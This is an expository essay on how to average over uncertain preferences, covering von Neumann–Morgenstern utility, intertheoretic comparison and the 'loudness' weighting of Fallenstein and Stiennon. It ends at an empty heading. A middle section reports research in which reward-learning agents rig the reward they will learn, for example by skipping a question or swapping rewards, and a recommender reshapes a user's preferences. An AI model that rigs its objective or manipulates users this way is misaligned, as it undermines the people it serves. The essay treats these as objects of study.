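# Representing uncertainty over preference relations in decision theory

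## Why averaging over possible preferences needs a common scale

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know how things will turn out. Most of it deals with uncertainty about facts. A mountaineer considering a summit attempt, for example, does not know whether the weather will hold, and the standard advice is to weigh each possible result by its probability and pick the act that does best on average. An agent can also be uncertain about which preferences it should act on. It may find two or more rankings of the same options credible to some degree, and have to choose before it learns which is right. The rankings and their probabilities do not provide enough information to average over the candidate preferences in the same way.

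People can be uncertain about their own values. Someone deciding whether to leave a well-paid job for a quieter one may be able to predict both lives in detail and still not know how much the money matters to them. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) treats this prudential uncertainty together with moral uncertainty, since both are doubts about what one has most reason to do.

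Philosophers have paid the most attention to uncertainty about which moral theory is true. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows what the money would do in either case, but she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she doesn't know what she ought to do. A government considering a carbon tax can face the same problem. It may know how the tax would affect present and future generations but have no settled view on how to weigh one group against the other.

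The preferences may also belong to someone else. An adviser or a machine choosing for another person has to guess what that person wants. *Loudness* (Fallenstein and Stiennon, 2014), a short technical note, starts from the extreme case of a very capable AI system whose goal is to do what people would have decided if they were smarter and had thought for longer. Such a system would realistically be unsure what they would have decided. It would have to decide how to act when its guesses conflict, and when to spend effort on finding out more, for instance by asking someone.

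Here, a hypothesis is a candidate for the preferences the agent should act on, such as a moral theory or a guess about a client's tastes. A credence is the agent's degree of belief in a hypothesis.

### Preferences over lotteries

A preference relation ranks options without assigning them numbers. If the options are all sure things, such as three holidays, the ranking gives only their order, so any numbers that are higher for preferred options represent it. Averages of such numbers are meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example in which a fair coin picks one option from a pair. If one pair is numbered 2 and 4 and another 0 and 5, the first pair has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps all four options in the same order, but the second pair now has the higher average, 5 against 3.

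The remedy is to rank lotteries as well as outcomes, where a lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If she is indifferent when that chance is 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her scale. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75, which is also the lottery's average value.

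In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which preference relations allow this. They have to satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks one lottery at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, it ranks the first at least as high as the third.
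- Continuity: if one lottery lies between two others in the ranking, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
- Independence: if the agent ranks one lottery at least as high as another, it still does so after mixing both, in the same proportion, with any third lottery.

Their theorem is that a preference relation satisfies all four exactly when there is a utility function, an assignment of numbers to outcomes, whose expected value ranks lotteries in the same order. The proof generalises the traveller's case. The worst outcome gets utility 0 and the best gets 1. Continuity makes every outcome in between exactly as good as some gamble between best and worst, and the chance of the best outcome in that gamble is the outcome's utility. Independence lets one replace each outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble without changing how good the lottery is. The lottery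 then reduces to a single gamble between best and worst, in which the chance of the best outcome is the lottery's expected utility. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives proofs of the theorem, including the uniqueness result discussed below, that the proof-checking program Lean 4 verifies.

People dispute the axioms. One may doubt that a rational agent must be able to compare every pair of options. Independence conflicts with a pattern of choice that the economist Maurice Allais described in the 1950s. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so independence rules out this pair of preferences, and no utility function fits them. These disputes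 can be set aside for now, because the difficulty with averaging arises even among hypotheses that satisfy all four axioms.

A common scale is needed because the theorem doesn't determine a unique utility function for each preference relation. Assigning 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff was arbitrary. If we assign them 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok gets 4. Each new number is four times the old one plus one, and the ranking of lotteries doesn't change. In general, if *u* represents a preference relation, so does *au* + *b* for any positive number *a* and any constant *b*, and no other function does. The change from *u* to *au* + *b* is called a positive affine transformation.

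The change preserves ratios of differences, so the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff in both versions. But these ratios only compare differences within a single preference relation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, two travellers could agree on the whole ranking, including the 3/4 lottery, while one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other considers it merely the least bad option.

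### The weighted average

Suppose every hypothesis satisfies the axioms. Choose one utility function for each, its representative, and write *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on for the representatives and *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on for the credences. The natural proposal is to choose the option *x* with the highest value of

*V*(*x*) = *p*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *p*₂*u*₂(*x*) + …

When the hypotheses are moral theories, MacAskill and Ord call this maximising expected choice-worthiness, where an option's choice-worthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. They describe this as the default view and say it had received little positive argument.

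Part of the case for averaging is the weakness of a simpler rule, which is to follow whichever theory one finds most probable. Suppose Sophie gives 60% credence to utilitarianism and 40% to a rival, and therefore acts as a utilitarian. Then she learns that her utilitarianism was really two slightly different theories, at 30% each, which agree completely about the choice in front of her. The rival is now her most probable theory, so under this rule she should do the opposite. Averaging avoids this reversal, at least if the two versions assign the same numbers to her options, because their 30% weights then add up to the original 60%.

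The average has its own sensitivity, though. Replace each representative *uᵢ* with *aᵢuᵢ* + *bᵢ*, which changes no preference relation. The new average is

*V*′(*x*) = *p*₁*a*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *p*₂*a*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + (*p*₁*b*₁ + *p*₂*b*₂ + …)

The bracketed term at the end does not depend on *x*, so it raises or lowers every option by the same amount, and the added constants do not affect the ranking. Each multiplier scales the credence in one hypothesis and so changes how much that hypothesis counts. If the multipliers are all equal, they rescale the whole average and the ranking stays the same, but if they differ, the ranking can change.

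A small example shows how much it can change. An agent can choose any of three certain outcomes, A, B and C. The agent has credence 0.6 in hypothesis 1, which assigns A, B and C utilities of 1, 0.4 and 0, and credence 0.4 in hypothesis 2, which assigns them utilities of 0, 0.8 and 1.

| Option | Hypothesis 1 (credence 0.6) | Hypothesis 2 (credence 0.4) | Average as written | Average with hypothesis 2 doubled | Average with hypothesis 2 times ten |
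|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | **0.60** | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.56 | **0.88** | 3.44 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | **4.00** |

With the utilities as written, A has the highest average. Doubling the utilities under hypothesis 2 gives B the highest average, and multiplying the original utilities by ten gives it to C. Neither change affects the credences, which stay at 0.6 and 0.4, or the preferences. Under hypothesis 2, B is still exactly as good as an 80% chance of C and a 20% chance of A, whether C is worth 2 and B 1.6, or C is worth 10 and B 8. Adding a constant to every utility under hypothesis 2 doesn't change which option has the highest average. If the constant is 100, the averages become 40.60 for A, 40.56 for B and 40.40 for C.

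If *k* is the multiplier on hypothesis 2, the averages are 0.6 for A, 0.24 + 0.32*k* for B and 0.4*k* for C. A has the highest average when *k* is below 1.125, B when it is between 1.125 and 3, and C when it is above 3. An agent that chose A would therefore be relying on the multiplier being less than an eighth above 1.

The numbers above run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best under both hypotheses. Requiring this scale is one possible rule for picking representatives, and Fallenstein and Stiennon raise it as a question. Adopting the rule means deciding that the gap between A and C matters exactly as much under hypothesis 1 as under hypothesis 2. Nothing in the two preference relations makes this true or false.

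### What the average is missing

Averaging over possible preferences requires a common unit but not a common zero, because adding a constant to one utility function doesn't change how the averages rank the options. MacAskill and colleagues call two theories unit-comparable when the difference between two options on one theory can meaningfully be expressed as a multiple of the difference between two options on the other. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, a paper on moral uncertainty, likens averaging across theories without unit-comparability to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius.

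Let [*u*] be the class of all utility functions that represent the same preference relation as *u*. Given two particular functions *u* and *v* and a credence *p*, the average *pu* + (1 − *p*)*v* is a utility function. But *p*[*u*] + (1 − *p*)[*v*] is not well defined, because different choices of functions from the two classes can give averages that rank the options differently.

The problem had already appeared in the computer science literature. In *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, Boutilier (2003) considered programs that make decisions for a user from a probability distribution over the user's possible utility functions. Such a program calculates an option's expected utility under each function, then takes the expectation of those results. Boutilier observed that the decisions depend on exactly how one writes the utility functions down, and asked under what conditions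 the method is sensible.

Some decisions are less sensitive to the choice of scale than the one between A, B and C. MacAskill and Ord describe a doctor, Susan, with one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. Giving Anne the whole vial produces 50 units of welfare for her, and giving it all to Charlotte produces 100 for Charlotte. If Susan splits it, each gets 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts as much as human welfare and that it counts for nothing. Since the two hypotheses agree about what Anne's welfare is worth, it is natural to measure both in that unit. The averages are then 50 for treating Anne, 50 for treating Charlotte and 73.5 for splitting the vial, which is a close second best on both hypotheses. Splitting would still have the highest average if the numbers for the hypothesis on which chimpanzees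 count were multiplied by anything from about a fiftieth to 24, so someone who distrusted the shared unit could still accept the answer.

Susan's hypotheses have human welfare in common, but many pairs of hypotheses have no such common element. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* gives the example of two theories, one on which only happiness has value and one on which only the cultivation of virtue does. Neither theory gives an exchange rate between the two. The problem looks worse when we are learning another agent's preferences, because the utility functions then only describe what the agent would choose. Fallenstein and Stiennon see no reason to suppose that the agent's preferences are "twice as strong" under one hypothesis as under another. They propose choosing a single number for each preference relation, which they call its loudness, instead of choosing credences and representatives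 separately.

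## How a prior and a choice of scales reduce to one weight per preference relation

The loudness note came out of a workshop that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) held in May 2014, and it was the workshop's first technical report, according to MIRI's announcement, *New report*. The note starts from the case of an AI system told to do what people would have decided on reflection. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) explains why the system's makers might choose such an indirect goal. For a concrete task, such as curing cancer and then waiting for instructions, it may be enough for the system to work out what its operators mean, but for larger goals the operators may not know that themselves.

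An indirect goal turns a question about values into a question about facts, so the machine can assign probabilities to the possible answers. But those probabilities don't supply a common scale. Fallenstein and Stiennon suggest that one could use a rule other than expected utility, but they keep expected utility and work out how much one has to specify before it gives an answer. They offer the formalism as a toy model, not as part of a real machine's design.

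### The model

The model has these parts:

- Outcomes. An outcome describes everything the agent might want to influence. If a machine is unsure whether to maximise paperclips or staples, an outcome is a pair of numbers, one for each.
- Hypotheses, which the note calls moralities. Each hypothesis *m* comes with a preference relation over lotteries that satisfies the four axioms, and with one chosen representative *u*ₘ.
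- Possible worlds. A world ω settles every fact the agent is unsure about, including which hypothesis is correct.
- Strategies. A strategy *s* is a complete plan, which lays down what the agent would do in every situation it might meet.
- An outcome *q*(ω, *s*) for each world and strategy.
- A prior P, which gives each world a probability. The agent's credence in a hypothesis, P(*m*), is the total probability of the worlds in which that hypothesis is correct.

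Strategies are complete plans, so they can include steps for finding out more. "Ask the person, then do A if she gives one answer and C if she gives the other" is a single strategy. Fallenstein and Stiennon see this as a key difference between their problem and that of combining many people's preferences, which has a large literature and which Soares also compares to theirs. An agent unsure which preferences are correct can look for evidence, but when members of a society have conflicting interests, there is no fact to discover about who is right. *Intertheoretic utility comparison: simple theory*, a post based on work with Ord, Cotton-Barratt and MacAskill, adds that bargaining between people involves threats and trades, whereas an agent unsure of its own utility function has no one else to bargain with.

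The expected utility of a strategy is

*EU*(*s*) = Σ P(ω) × *u*ₘ(*q*(ω, *s*))

where the sum runs over all worlds and *m* is the hypothesis that is correct in ω.

### From the prior to the weights

The derivation begins by taking each representative apart. Let floor(*u*) be the lowest utility that *u* gives to any outcome, and let scale(*u*) be the highest utility minus the lowest. Subtracting the floor and dividing by the scale gives a normalised function, norm(*u*), which is 0 for the worst outcome and 1 for the best. So

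*u* = scale(*u*) × norm(*u*) + floor(*u*)

Replacing *u* with *au* + *b* multiplies the scale by *a* and may change the floor, but it doesn't change the normalised function norm(*u*). The scale and the floor therefore contain everything arbitrary about the choice of representative, and norm(*u*) depends only on the preference relation.

Putting this into the formula for expected utility gives two sums:

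*EU*(*s*) = Σ P(ω) × scale(*u*ₘ) × norm(*u*ₘ)(*q*(ω, *s*)) + Σ P(ω) × floor(*u*ₘ)

The strategy *s* doesn't appear in the second sum, so we can drop it, like any constant added to every option. In the first sum, each world's probability now comes with the scale of the hypothesis that is correct there. Let *Z* be the total of P(ω) × scale(*u*ₘ) over all worlds. Dividing everything by *Z* doesn't affect the ranking either, and it turns the products into a new distribution over worlds:

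P′(ω) = P(ω) × scale(*u*ₘ) / *Z*

These numbers are never negative and sum to one. An agent that maximises expected utility with the prior P and the representatives it happened to choose ranks strategies the same way as one that uses P′ and the normalised functions.

The loudness of a hypothesis, L(*m*), is the total of P′ over the worlds in which *m* is correct. All those worlds share one scale, so this comes to

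L(*m*) = P(*m*) × scale(*u*ₘ) / *Z*

This is the weight of the hypothesis: credence times scale, divided by the sum of those products for all hypotheses.

The choice between A, B and C shows how the weights work. The credences were 0.6 in hypothesis 1, with utilities 1, 0.4 and 0, and 0.4 in hypothesis 2, with utilities 0, 0.8 and 1. Both scales are 1, so the weights equal the credences. Doubling the utilities under hypothesis 2 makes its scale 2. The products are then 0.6 and 0.8, *Z* is 1.4, and the weights are 3/7 and 4/7. (The note keeps all utilities between 0 and 1, but halving the numbers under hypothesis 1 instead gives the same weights.)

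If *w* is the weight of hypothesis 2, the three options have these values:

- A: 1 − *w*
- B: 0.4(1 − *w*) + 0.8*w* = 0.4 + 0.4*w*
- C: *w*

A is best while *w* is below 3/7, B is best between 3/7 and 2/3, and C is best above 2/3. The weight *w* is 0.4 with the original utilities, 4/7 (about 0.57) after doubling and 20/23 (about 0.87) after multiplying by ten, which is why the choice moved from A to B and then to C. We need only *w* to predict the choice. An agent with credence 0.4 in hypothesis 2 and a scale of 2 makes the same choices as one with credence 0.1 and a scale of 12, because both have a weight of 4/7.

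### What the rescaling leaves alone

The weights replace only part of the prior. Within a single hypothesis, every world's probability gets the same multiplier, so the worlds keep their relative probabilities. The scale and *Z* cancel, so P′(ω)/L(*m*) = P(ω)/P(*m*).

Suppose the agent can ask someone which hypothesis is correct, and her answer is right nine times in ten under either hypothesis. There are then four possible worlds. With the doubled utilities for hypothesis 2, they look like this:

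| Correct hypothesis | Her answer | P | Scale | P × scale | P′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.386 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.043 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.057 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.36 | 2 | 0.72 | 0.514 |

Given hypothesis 2, the chance of a right answer is 0.9 both before the rescaling (0.36/0.40) and after it (0.72/0.80), so we can use the weights to work out whether asking is worthwhile. If the agent asks, then takes A if she says 1 and C if she says 2, it gets the best outcome nine times in ten under either hypothesis and the worst outcome otherwise, so this plan has a value of 0.9. Without asking, the best option is B, with a value of about 0.63. The agent should therefore ask unless asking reduces the value by more than about 0.27 on the same scale.

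The overall chance of each answer does change, however. She says 2 with probability 0.42 under P and about 0.56 under P′. An agent betting on what she will say should use P.

### Counting the free numbers

With *n* hypotheses, the credences contain *n* − 1 free numbers, because they must sum to one. Each representative adds a floor and a scale, so the total is 3*n* − 1. The weights contain only *n* − 1 free numbers, so for two hypotheses, five numbers reduce to one. The other 2*n* make no difference to any choice. They are the *n* floors, one common multiplier for all the scales, and *n* − 1 ways of raising a hypothesis's credence while lowering its scale to match. These counts exclude the probabilities of worlds given each hypothesis, which are needed both before and after the reduction.

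Conversely, if all credences are positive, any set of weights corresponds to a set of representatives, which we get by multiplying each normalised function by L(*m*)/P(*m*). For weights of 3/7 and 4/7 and credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the multipliers are about 0.71 and 1.43, so the scale under hypothesis 2 is again twice the scale under hypothesis 1.

Because this correspondence runs both ways, Fallenstein and Stiennon suggest that one might as well choose the weights directly. They consider the objection that credences are easier to think about, and that anyone with good intuitions about both credences and scales should start from those intuitions. They reply that people clearly have intuitions about credences, but that it is much less clear they have any about scales. The algebra shows that the two procedures can produce the same decisions, but not which is the better starting point. Someone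 with a firm view about a scale can still use it to calculate a weight.

### Infinite outcomes and indifferent hypotheses

Fallenstein and Stiennon checked their result only for a finite set of outcomes, though they hoped it would extend to infinite ones. With finitely many outcomes, every utility function has a highest and a lowest value. But if the number of paperclips has no limit and each extra paperclip is worth as much as the last, there is no highest utility, so the scale is infinite and norm(*u*) doesn't exist.

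The note rules this out by requiring utilities between 0 and 1. This restricts which preferences are allowed, because some utilities can't be made to fit that range without changing the preferences they represent. For example, scoring *n* paperclips as *n*/(*n* + 1) keeps every score below 1 and still ranks more paperclips higher. But if utility is the number of paperclips, one paperclip for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of two or none, whereas under the new scores the certain paperclip is worth 1/2 and the gamble 1/3.

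The trouble here is mostly the choice of normalisation. The derivation needs each representative to be a positive multiple of a fixed normalised function, plus a constant. We could set the gap between no paperclips and one paperclip to 1, provided no hypothesis makes the two equally good. The same steps would then work if all the sums are finite.

With infinitely many hypotheses, *Z* can be infinite even if each utility function is bounded. For example, if the credences are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the scales are 2, 4, 8 and so on, then each credence times its scale is 1, so their sum *Z* is infinite and no weights exist. If all the representatives lie between 0 and 1, no scale exceeds 1, so *Z* is at most 1.

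The other extreme is a hypothesis on which all outcomes are equally good. Its utility function is constant and its scale is 0, so normalising it would mean dividing by zero. Fallenstein and Stiennon set its normalised utility to 0 everywhere. Its weight is then 0 whatever its credence. An agent with credence 0.5 in such a hypothesis, 0.3 in hypothesis 1 and 0.2 in hypothesis 2 gives hypotheses 1 and 2 the same weights, 0.6 and 0.4, as an agent that had never considered the constant one. This seems right for making decisions, since the constant hypothesis gives no reason to prefer anything, but it means that one can't infer the agent's credence in that hypothesis from the weights. If every hypothesis with positive credence has a constant utility function, *Z* is 0 and no weights exist, but the agent doesn't need any, since all its strategies are equally good. *Intertheoretic utility comparison: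 simple theory* avoids both cases by giving constant utility functions zero probability.

### If actions could change which hypothesis is correct

The floors cancel because, in the model, the correct hypothesis depends only on the world, while the outcome depends on both the world and the strategy. If the strategy could affect which hypothesis is correct, the sum of P(ω) × floor(*u*ₘ) would differ between strategies, and we could no longer drop it.

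*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor, and who will adopt the career recommended by the first parent they ask. The mother is certain to say banker and the father doctor. Whatever the child does, the banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1, except that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both.

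| Child asks | Utility under the banker function | Utility under the doctor function | Function the child adopts | Utility that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better under both functions. But a child who maximises the function they end up with will ask the mother, because that yields 9 and asking the father yields 1. In the loudness note's terms, the banker function has a floor of 9, the doctor function has a floor of 0, and both have a scale of 1. Their normalised versions are identical, with 0 for asking the mother and 1 for asking the father, so asking the father is better under any set of weights. The child asks the mother only because the floors differ. Subtracting 20 from every utility under the banker function doesn't change its preference relation, but asking the mother then yields −11, so the child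 asks the father.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's choices can shift the reward function it should expect to learn. They prove that a process is riggable exactly when some mixture-preserving relabeling of the reward functions makes the agent's best policy certain to do worse than some alternative on every function it might learn.

They also trained simulated agents on a small grid with money in one square and a stethoscope in another. The banker reward function gave 10 for reaching the money, and the doctor function gave 1 for reaching the stethoscope. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1. In one version, both parents would have answered "doctor" if asked, but the agent's reward stayed an even mixture of the two functions until it asked. The agent learned to go directly to the money without asking, which scored 4.9 by the mixture but −0.1 by the doctor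 function. In the loudness model, an agent couldn't gain by not asking, because the doctor function would be correct whether or not it asked.

The assumption does more than cancel the floors. In another of their examples, a coin decides whether an agent plays chess as white, with a reward for white winning, or as black, with a reward for white not winning. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so a constant added to either would cancel. But the agent gains by swapping, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The loudness model rules out this swap, because it changes which side the agent plays given each reward, and in that model no strategy can alter the probabilities of worlds given a hypothesis.

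Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on what the hypotheses are about. Armstrong and colleagues compare two instructions about an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in the envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. If it is told instead to maximise the reward someone would have written had it never been switched on, it cannot influence which reward that is. A goal about what people would have decided can take this second form if its designers specify a hypothetical situation that the agent's behaviour does not affect.

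A goal of satisfying people's actual preferences, as they stand from day to day, has no fixed target. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Bob, whom a recommendation system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob at first rates being shown conspiracy material at −100, but rates it at 100 once the system has changed him. A system that adds up Bob's ratings at the time of each recommendation will change him whenever it has more than two steps, because the later gains outweigh the initial loss. The paper compares eight objectives for such cases, and each either encourages influence that people may not want or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that a person has one true set of preferences underneath the changing ones, and expect that if it exists, it can't be accessed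 in practice. If they are right, the loudness model fits uncertainty about a fixed moral truth better than it fits uncertainty about what a particular person wants.

### How the weights depend on the normalisation

The reduction still works under a normalisation other than worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1, but the weights change. For instance, we could set the gap between A and B, or the gap between B and C, to 1 under both hypotheses. In the original utilities, the gap between A and B is 0.6 under hypothesis 1 and 0.8 under hypothesis 2, and the gap between B and C is 0.4 and 0.2 respectively. These gaps replace the scales in the formula for the weights. For the gap between B and C, the products are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so the weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

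| Normalisation | Weight of hypothesis 2, original utilities | Weight of hypothesis 2, doubled utilities | B is best when this weight is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome 0, best outcome 1 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.43 and 0.67 |
| Gap between A and B is 1 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.50 and 0.73 |
| Gap between B and C is 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.27 and 0.50 |

In every row, the agent picks A with the original utilities and B with the doubled ones. The thresholds move with the weights. But a weight of 0.40 on hypothesis 2 goes with choosing A in the top row and B in the bottom row, whereas a credence of 0.4 is the same credence however one normalises the utility functions. Fallenstein and Stiennon therefore deny that the numerical values of the weights have an epistemic meaning on their own, even though the weights satisfy the mathematical definition of a probability distribution.

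Even under a single rule, the weights can change when the list of outcomes does. Suppose we go back to the original utilities, keep the same credences, and add a fourth outcome, D, with a utility of 0.5 under hypothesis 1 and −1 under hypothesis 2. The utilities under hypothesis 2 now run from −1 to 1, so its scale is 2 and its weight rises from 0.4 to 4/7. The values of A, B, C and D are about 0.71, 0.69, 0.57 and 0.21. A is still the best option, although with only three outcomes a weight of 4/7 on hypothesis 2 made B the best.

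## What happens when the relative scale is itself uncertain

So far, each hypothesis has had one representative and therefore one scale. But an agent can be sure how a hypothesis ranks the options and still be unsure how much is at stake if that hypothesis is correct. We can model this by putting the prior on utility functions instead of preference relations, so that the same relation can appear several times at different scales.

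### The mean scale

Each world now settles which preference relation *r* is correct and also the scale at which it applies, *k*(ω). The earlier derivation needs only one change. Suppose an option leads to the same lottery in every world. Its normalised utility under *r* is then the same in all the worlds where *r* is correct, and the number multiplying it is the sum of P(ω) × *k*(ω) over those worlds. That sum equals P(*r*) times E[*k* | *r*], the mean scale given *r*, which averages the scale over those worlds in proportion to their probabilities. So the weight of the relation is

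L(*r*) = P(*r*) × E[*k* | *r*] / *Z*

where *Z* is the mean scale over all worlds. If a relation has only one possible scale, this is the old formula.

The agent again chooses among A, B and C, with credences of 0.6 in hypothesis 1 and 0.4 in hypothesis 2. Hypothesis 1 has a scale of 1, and the scale of hypothesis 2 is equally likely to be 0.25 or 3.75. The mean scale of hypothesis 2 is 2, so its weight is 4/7 and the agent chooses B, as it would if it were certain the scale was 2. It would choose A if it knew the scale was 0.25, and C if it knew the scale was 3.75.

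When the relative scale is uncertain, the agent needs the rescaled probabilities of the worlds as well as the weights, unless the scale is independent of everything else that affects the outcome. Suppose a plan leads to C if the scale of hypothesis 2 is 3.75 and to A if it is 0.25. Given hypothesis 2, the plan has an even chance of C, the best outcome. But the world where it succeeds counts fifteen times as much as the world where it fails, so under that hypothesis the plan is as good as a 94% chance of C. In the model of Fallenstein and Stiennon, rescaling leaves the probabilities of worlds given a hypothesis unchanged only because each hypothesis has a single scale.

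The mean scale must also be finite. If the possible scales under a single hypothesis are 2, 4, 8 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the mean is infinite, the same problem this series caused across infinitely many hypotheses. Even if an agent is 99% sure the scale is 1 and spreads only the other 1% over this series, the mean is infinite, so the agent has no weights.

Finally, all the scales must be in the same unit. The formula adds scales from different worlds and hypotheses, which makes sense only if a scale of 2 means the same amount in each.

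### One ranking, many theories

In *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty*, Stefan Riedener describes a view, which he attributes to the philosophers Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli, that a moral theory is more than an ordering of options. Infinitely many theories correspond to each ordering, and they differ in how inflated their value functions are. A single preference relation could therefore apply at two different scales, which may seem odd because nothing in the relation distinguishes them. On this view, comparing two orderings correctly is just a matter of having credence in the right versions of them.

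MacAskill and colleagues call one theory an amplified version of another if both have the same ratios of value differences but every difference is larger on the first. Their main example is a woman who thinks that the welfare of her family and friends matters more than that of strangers, then comes to believe that everyone's welfare matters equally. She might decide that relationships add no value, so that her friends matter only as much as she thought strangers did. Or she might decide that she stands in a morally important relationship to everybody, so that strangers matter as much as she thought her friends did. Both views rank all options alike. If a stranger's welfare used to count for 1 and a friend's for 10, everyone's counts for 1 on the first view and 10 on the second. If she finds the two views equally likely, the expected weight of each person's welfare is 5.5.

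MacAskill and colleagues argue that these are two different beliefs. Disappointment would fit the first, because her friends matter less than she thought, while wonder might fit the second. The theories also give different explanations of why killing is wrong, since on the second, a killer both reduces welfare and violates a relationship. And she could have reason to find one theory more plausible, for example if she thinks it metaphysically strange that a relationship could add value at all.

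The example is convincing, but it depends heavily on the view she used to hold. On that view, both strangers and friends have value, which provides a unit for comparing 1 and 10. Someone who had never held that view would have to rely on the different explanations, which don't include numbers.

MacAskill and colleagues also apply the idea to harder cases. Prioritarianism holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and there is no obvious way to convert its units of value into those of utilitarianism. They propose spreading credence over many versions of prioritarianism that rank options the same way. One version values a year of healthy life for a typical person in a rich country about as much as utilitarianism does, and another values it a million times as much. They think we should have much more credence in the first, and that any probability distribution over the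 versions is enough to calculate an expectation.

A distribution over the relative scale is enough only if its mean is finite, and even then unlikely versions can determine the result. With 99% credence in the version that agrees with utilitarianism about that year of life and 1% in the million-fold version, the mean scale is about 10,000. The second version contributes more to the mean than the first unless one's credence in it is below about one in a million, and few people have intuitions about credences that small.

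MacAskill and colleagues accept that theories with high stakes can swamp the others, but deny that this counts against comparisons between theories. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. That possibility would have dominated any calculation of expected utility until physicists ruled it out, but this was no reason to think that the destruction of the planet would be less bad. MacAskill and colleagues regard tiny probabilities of enormous stakes as a problem for decision theory in general. Even so, an agent has more evidence for estimating the chance that the atmosphere will ignite than the chance that a moral theory is amplified a million times.

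### When only the ratio is known

An agent often has an opinion only about how two scales compare. Suppose it finds hypotheses 1 and 2 equally likely and thinks that, whichever is correct, the scale of hypothesis 2 is equally likely to be four times that of hypothesis 1 or a quarter of it. This looks symmetrical, so one might expect the two hypotheses to get equal weights.

If we set the scale of hypothesis 1 to 1, the scale of hypothesis 2 is either 4 or 1/4, with a mean of 2.125. The weight of hypothesis 2 is then 2.125/3.125, or 0.68. If we instead set the scale of hypothesis 2 to 1, the scale of hypothesis 1 has a mean of 2.125, and the weight of hypothesis 2 is 0.32. With the utilities from the example, C is best when the weight of hypothesis 2 is above 2/3, and A is best when it is below 3/7, so changing the unit switches the choice from C to A.

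| Scale set to 1 | Scales of hypotheses 1 and 2 if the ratio is 4 | Scales if the ratio is 1/4 | Mean scales | Weight of hypothesis 2 | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1's | 1 and 4 | 1 and 1/4 | 1 and 2.125 | 0.68 | C |
| Hypothesis 2's | 1/4 and 1 | 4 and 1 | 2.125 and 1 | 0.32 | A |
| Whichever is smaller | 1 and 4 | 4 and 1 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0.50 | B |

A change of unit normally multiplies every scale by the same number, which doesn't affect the weights, but here the number differs between worlds. Going from the first row to the second divides both scales by 4 in worlds where the ratio is 4, and multiplies both by 4 in worlds where it is 1/4. The worlds where the ratio is 1/4 therefore count sixteen times as much, relative to the others, as they did in the first row. The two rows are different priors over utility functions, and both are compatible with the agent's opinion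 about the ratio.

It is compatible with many others too. Let *x* be the smaller scale in the worlds where the ratio is 4, and *y* the smaller scale in the worlds where it is 1/4. The weight of hypothesis 2 is then (4*x* + *y*)/(5*x* + 5*y*), which can take any value between 0.2 and 0.8, depending on *x*/*y*. Each of the three options is best somewhere in that range. The effect is smaller with ratios of 2 and 1/2. The mean is then 1.25, the weights of hypothesis 2 are 0.56 and 0.44, and B is best at both weights.

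It is a mistake to average the ratio of two scales, *k*₁ and *k*₂. If *k*₂/*k*₁ is equally likely to be 4 or 1/4, then *k*₂/*k*₁ and *k*₁/*k*₂ both have a mean of 2.125, even though they always multiply to 1. Averaging the scales themselves avoids this problem. Once *k*₁ and *k*₂ are in a common unit, the ratio of their means is a definite number that stays the same if both are converted to another common unit. Averaging *k*₂/*k*₁ gives the same answer only if *k*₁ is uncorrelated with that ratio. Someone who sets the scale of hypothesis 1 to 1 in every world is assuming this, usually without noticing.

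### Two elephants and a human

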